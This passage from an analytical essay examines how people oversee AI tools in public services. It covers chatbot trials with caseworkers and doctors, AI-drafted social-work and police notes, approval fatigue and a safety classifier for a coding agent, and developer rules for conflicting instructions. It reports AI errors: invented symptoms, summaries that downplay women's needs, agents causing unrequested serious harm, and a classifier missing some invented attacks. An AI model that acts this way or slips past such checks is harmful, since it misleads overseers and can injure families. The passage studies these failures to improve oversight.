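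This would move responsibility to the people who choose the system, which is where it belongs if Bovens and Zouridis are right. It might have stopped Robodebt, because a published legal justification would have prompted lawyers outside the government to examine the averaging. But officials who left inconvenient advice out of a proposal to ministers could also leave it out of a public report. A review is more likely to work if somebody outside the agency can demand the underlying documents.

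Agencies would need approval before launching a tool and again before changing its thresholds, defaults or possible recommendations. ICE's tool, for example, went through 19 versions in about four years before ICE removed the release recommendation in 2017. An elected government that wanted more detention might still have approved that change, but it would have had to defend it in public, which fits Hausman's suggestion that such changes should be made transparently. The review would also have to cover management targets, because a test of nH Predict's accuracy would not detect a rule that staff must stay within 1 per cent of its predictions.

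The required tests could also mislead, because laboratory cases leave out the callers, queues and supervisors of real work. A small county may not be able to afford good experiments, though it could use evidence from similar agencies or start with a limited trial. And if agencies must prove that a new system works but never have to examine their existing decisions, they may keep a worse process because it uses no algorithm.

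## Trials and usage data on language-model assistants and agents

Almost all the evidence so far comes from systems that showed operators a score or a short recommendation, while the operators learned about the case independently. A language model can also read the file, transcribe the phone call and write the record, and an agent can then act on what it has written. With such an agent, the hotline screener would approve a series of steps rather than weigh one number. The agent might transcribe the teacher's call, search the family's records, summarise them in half a page, draft the decision and prepare an email to the school.

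Mistakes are harder to find in this kind of output. A summary might contain eleven accurate sentences and one false one, all in the same confident tone. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), fluent explanations make a model's output seem more credible, and an agent's error can carry into its later steps. If the summary leaves out the family's move, the draft decision and the email will too, so comparing the three won't expose the error.

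The agent may also remove the operator's main advantage. Colorado's teams and Allegheny's screeners could improve on a risk score partly because they had the new allegation, which the score left out. An agent that has transcribed the call also has the details about the aunt and the lost flat. The screener still knows how the teacher sounded, and she can ask new questions. But if she listens less closely because she expects a summary, she could end up with less information than the agent.

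### Benefits caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment close to frontline public work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 per cent.

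Caseworkers who worked alone got 49 per cent of the questions right. Those who had chatbots averaged 57 per cent when the chatbots were 53 to 73 per cent accurate, 73 per cent when they were 80 to 93 per cent accurate, and 76 per cent when they were nearly perfect. Caseworkers in the last group would have got almost full marks if they had followed every suggestion.

Wrong suggestions did a lot of harm. The table covers the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the accuracy above which a chatbot helps more than it harms.

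| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | How often the chatbot must be right to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | more than 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | more than 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | more than 17% |

On an easy question, a correct suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 45. Caseworkers knew little about the hard questions, so even a poor chatbot would have helped with those. The real chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85 per cent of the study's questions correctly. An agency could therefore gain a lot from it on hard questions but perhaps very little on easy ones. The 81 per cent threshold is rough because it depends on four questions.

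Caseworkers relied too much on inaccurate chatbots and too little on accurate ones, apparently because they couldn't tell them apart. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04). They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and their agreement with the chatbot did not differ significantly between more and less accurate versions.

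The experiment gave caseworkers little chance to do better. They had no private information because everything about the client was on the screen, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. More than a third failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers are also distracted on the job. Caseworkers took about as long with the chatbot (a median of 37 seconds per question) as without it (38 seconds). Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* also describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles in which caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

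### Doctors with wrong advice

Training might help operators catch a model's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

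Doctors given advice with errors in half of their cases scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The loss in the cases with errors was probably about twice as large, because the other half had none. Using the advice was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

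The Pakistani trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap reflects the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. In the caseworker experiment, which did have such a group, roughly two-thirds of the gap between correct and wrong suggestions came from the benefit of the correct ones. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, so although 20 hours of training didn't prevent the problem, it may have reduced it.

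Gosciak and colleagues suggest that chatbots could quote the relevant policy so that caseworkers can check an answer. A study of dermatologists suggests that this could both help and harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer 16 questions each, first on their own. The doctors then saw an answer from a model that searches medical literature and cites its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer.

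Doctors' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent with the model's help, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The help was risky when the model was wrong and the doctor had been right. In those cases, doctors kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the cited sources supported the model's answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did.

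These numbers are small. The doctors' opinions of the sources also were not randomly assigned, so a doctor who already doubted her answer may have been more easily convinced by a citation. Still, the study shows how a check can fail even when an operator carries it out, because she can open the source, find a passage that seems to fit, and give up a correct answer.

Other medical trials fit the earlier finding that a person with AI often does worse than the AI alone. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues gave doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but neither did clearly better than the AI alone. These trials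 used written cases, with no patient to question or examine.

### Social-work notes that staff have to check

Many social workers in Britain now record their conversations with families and let a language model write the notes. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026), a director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. In the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, her colleague Oliver Bruff described the institute's 39 interviews, mostly with social workers. Most interviewees said the tools saved time, and some had been able to work normal hours for the first time in years.

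The interviewees differed widely in how they checked the drafts. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the official system, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. One found that the draft described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and removed them. No interviewee thought such errors were getting into their own records, but several had seen possible ones in colleagues' records.

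Nobody knows how often this happens. Bruff said that councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save, which is understandable for a council that bought one because it was short of staff. But staff can also save time by not checking the notes. In Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, a pilot team saved up to nine hours a week on average. The council requires staff to edit every note and asks managers to review the quality of records, but neither check measures how many false statements remain.

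LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes research which found that Gemma, a Google model, played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised care notes. A social worker who reads one woman's summary may find every sentence defensible, and would notice the difference only if she also saw the summary of a man with identical needs. Somebody therefore has to look for this kind of error across many cases.

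People who rely on social care seem to put great trust in a social worker's check of an AI summary. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, showed each of 1,102 carers in England one of three versions of a care assessment. When the social worker took her own notes, carers who agreed that she had enough information for a fair decision outnumbered those who disagreed by 39 percentage points. The margin was 43 points when she reviewed an AI summary, but when she used the summary without checking it, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 14 points. Carers in the review group read that the social worker had made sure the summary was accurate, so their answers do not show how they would judge a quick skim.

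The share of drafts that staff edit is a poor measure of how well they check them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors who oversaw consultations reported a clinically significant reason to edit the notes in 40 per cent of instances. An independent panel compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care. Many of the edits only shortened the text. The panel may have missed real improvements, since people disagree about what makes a good note. Even so, an agency that counted edits as corrections would have been too optimistic.

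*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with doctors' final versions and found that when doctors rewrote passages, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. This suggests that the drafts often sounded more certain than the doctors were. In a child protection record, the difference between "the bruise was" and "the bruise may have been" could matter in court years later.

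### Police supervisors and AI-assisted reports

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. Axon's *Draft One Product Card* states that officers must review the draft, fill in blanks and sign off on its accuracy. A supervisor normally has to approve the report as well.

Adams and colleagues gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had approved reports for an average of 22 years. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, officers had written 20 of the reports with the Draft One software. The supervisors could not tell which ones, and they approved about 22 per cent of reports whether or not an officer had used it.

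Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (p = 0.038). This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared six qualities and found no difference in the overall score. If the six comparisons were independent, at least one difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five. All six estimates favoured the conventional reports, but one person's ratings of the same report tend to be correlated. The supervisors also hadn't seen the incidents, so they could judge only whether a report seemed accurate.

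The software drafts reports from a transcript, so it leaves out anything an officer saw but did not say aloud. Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them as often as the unassisted ones. The ACLU takes the ratings as a sign that experienced managers aren't fooled. The identical approval rates are more informative, because an operator's doubts don't protect anyone if she approves the report anyway.

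The first check is even harder to assess, because the digital rights group EFF found that Draft One saves neither its draft nor the officer's edits. Once the officer has pasted the text into the report, nobody can count the corrections. Some errors are hard to miss. Techdirt describes a case in Heber City, Utah, where the software picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. A wrong street name or a missing "not" would be much easier to overlook. Careful reading also takes time. In Anchorage, review used up some of the time the software saved, according to the deputy police chief, whom EFF quotes.

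### Approving an agent's actions

Operators of an agent that takes actions must decide what to permit as well as check what it writes. The best data on this come from Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. Most of its users are programmers, not public officials. They can usually test whether the result works, and many mistakes are easy to undo. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users had to approve every command and file change by default until recently.

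Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate would be reasonable even if users read every one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more worrying possibility, approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

To find out which it was, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each tester's session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate program that decides whether to allow an action. The table is calculated from the published counts.

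| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89 per cent. Requiring both to approve each command would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the human check would have added almost nothing. Testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

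This is strong evidence that people stop reading routine requests, but weaker evidence about how they would protect something they cared about, because the testers were not working on their own projects. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100 per cent, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many safe commands its classifier stops. Anthropic also sells the product and had a reason to want fewer interruptions.

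Its data from real use also favour the classifier. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. A further weakness of these data is that users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

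### What experienced users do

New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026. The share rises above 40 per cent among users with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, in about 9 per cent of its turns, up from 5 per cent.

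These trends are compatible because someone who approves each step can stop a mistake by refusing, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work. The study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, as reposted by The Greek Courier), cautions that they may also simply have got round to changing a setting. People who dislike the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group is not just the new group with more practice.

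Neither an override rate nor an interruption rate measures whether people stepped in at the right moment. A failed test gives a programmer a reason to look more closely, but a caseworker whose agent has written to the wrong relative may not learn of the mistake until the relative calls.

### What can replace constant prompts

Anthropic has started to make the classifier the default in place of individual approvals. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to take one of them has to switch out of classifier mode or run the command herself. In tests with attacks invented by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier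 missed 12 per cent of the attacks at first and 7 per cent after improvements.

Another design runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where it can't touch anything important, so few actions need approval. Anthropic describes this as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability. An agency could similarly give an agent a copy of a family's file and no access to email.

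Users can also review larger pieces of work. When Claude Code presents a plan before it starts, users reject 39 per cent of the plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of these rejections probably mean only that the user had a better idea. But a plan also gives the user more to consider, and it comes before they have approved a long series of requests. Other users focus on checking work that affects somebody else. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent work alone on his own code but checks each review it writes of a colleague's code before it goes out. According to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), the agent also often stops by itself to ask for clarification.

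Public agencies could copy some parts of these designs more easily than others. Sending a child's records to an outside address resembles the leaks that the classifier already blocks, and an agency can write a rule against it. Wrongly closing a neglect report is harder to block, because the action is the same whether the decision is right or wrong. A classifier that catches 89 per cent of destructive commands may catch none of these mistakes. For high-stakes changes to live software, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

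### Whose instructions an agent follows

When an operator disagrees with a risk score, the agency's rules determine what happens. An AI agent also receives instructions in ordinary language from both the agency that set it up and the operator using it, and these can conflict. Model developers publish documents describing how they want their models to handle such conflicts.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls the person typing, such as a caseworker, the "user". Under this constitution, the model should treat the deploying organisation roughly as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer, and follow its unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate purpose. The organisation may widen or narrow what users can change, within limits set by Anthropic, but it can't remove every protection. For example, the model should always be willing to tell users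 what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Earlier versions ranked OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the new version, a model should serve what people value, within OpenAI's firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of what they value.

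Suppose a county instructs its agent not to close a high-risk report without a supervisor's approval. The screener has spoken to the aunt, is satisfied that the child is safe, and tells the agent to close the report. Under Anthropic's constitution, the agent should refuse, because the county has a legitimate reason for the restriction. It should also tell the screener plainly that it can't close the report, and it could offer to draft a request to the supervisor explaining what the aunt said. The ranking in OpenAI's earlier versions leads to the same result.

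If the county had instructed the agent to let screeners close reports with a written reason, the agent should close the report and record the screener's reason. The decision is harder when the policy doesn't mention the situation, because the agent has to work out what the county would have wanted. The screener's instruction is good evidence of what she wants, but not of what the county would accept. A careful agent would probably ask, but a county that leaves such gaps is in effect letting the model decide how much discretion its screeners have.

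These documents mostly protect the deploying organisation's authority over its own staff. That makes sense for an employer, but it gives them limited help when the policy itself is wrong. Someone like Colleen Taylor, who warned her managers about Robodebt, could not expect an agent to stop applying the averaging rule at her request unless the model recognised the rule as clearly unlawful. The documents also describe what the developers intend, and a model may behave differently on a live case.

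### Which findings about scores carry over to agents

The break-even condition and the finding that people struggle to identify wrong outputs both apply to any output that an operator can reject, whether it is a score, a paragraph or a proposed email. The students in Zurich changed a model's worst estimates no more often than its better ones, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles followed good and bad chatbots alike. In both experiments, little on the screen distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and fluent text is unlikely to make them easier to tell apart.

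The effect of habit should also carry over, and may be stronger. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected deference to grow with experience, and Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. An agent can request more approvals in an hour than a risk model produces scores in a week. However, a social worker may care more about a family than a paid tester does about somebody else's code.

Agencies that worry about the effort of overriding an AI tool should worry more when the tool writes drafts. Virginia's pretrial officers have to justify a departure in writing because the state chose to require it, but correcting an AI draft takes more work than accepting it even if the agency requires nothing. The people who configure an agent also have at least as much influence as those who removed the release recommendation from ICE's tool, since changing one sentence in the instructions can alter every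 summary and letter.

The results that favoured human judgment are less likely to carry over if they depended on people knowing facts the system lacked. If the agent has the whole call and file, the screener is closer to the position of the bail judges, who had much the same facts as their algorithm and mostly predicted worse. Some models, however, have used such material poorly. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that language models could follow the themes of a Canadian child welfare case but couldn't reliably identify which notes concerned the family's goals. *Street-Level AI* (2025) found that models' rankings of homeless households barely correlated with established scoring systems. But newer models may do much better, and agreement with an established score is a doubtful test when the score may be wrong.

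How much private information remains depends on the job. A police officer sees things that a microphone can't record. Bruff's interviewees reported that some children become uncomfortable when a social worker switches on a recorder. Those children may talk more freely once it is off. A call screener has less of this advantage, because nearly everything she learns comes over a phone line that the agent can transcribe. The agent may even pick up information she misses. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues tested an AI note-taker with four South Korean social workers, who said it brought up information they had missed in interviews.

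Allegheny's screeners may have made up for wrong scores because they had two separate sources, the caller's account and the county's database. An agent that summarises both can put the same error into everything the screener reads. Even a skilled screener would then have nothing to compare the summary with unless she went back to the recording or the records. But she can check a factual claim in a summary against the file in a minute or two, whereas nobody can check a forecast of removal until two years have passed. The poor record of people who overrode forecasts is therefore weak evidence about how well they would correct factual errors when they have time to look.

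A score has no effect until somebody acts on it, so a person could still have stopped every error in the score trials. An agent may already have acted by the time a person sees the error. If it uses a wrong address and emails a family's former landlord about a report, the screener can override its next step but can't undo the disclosure.
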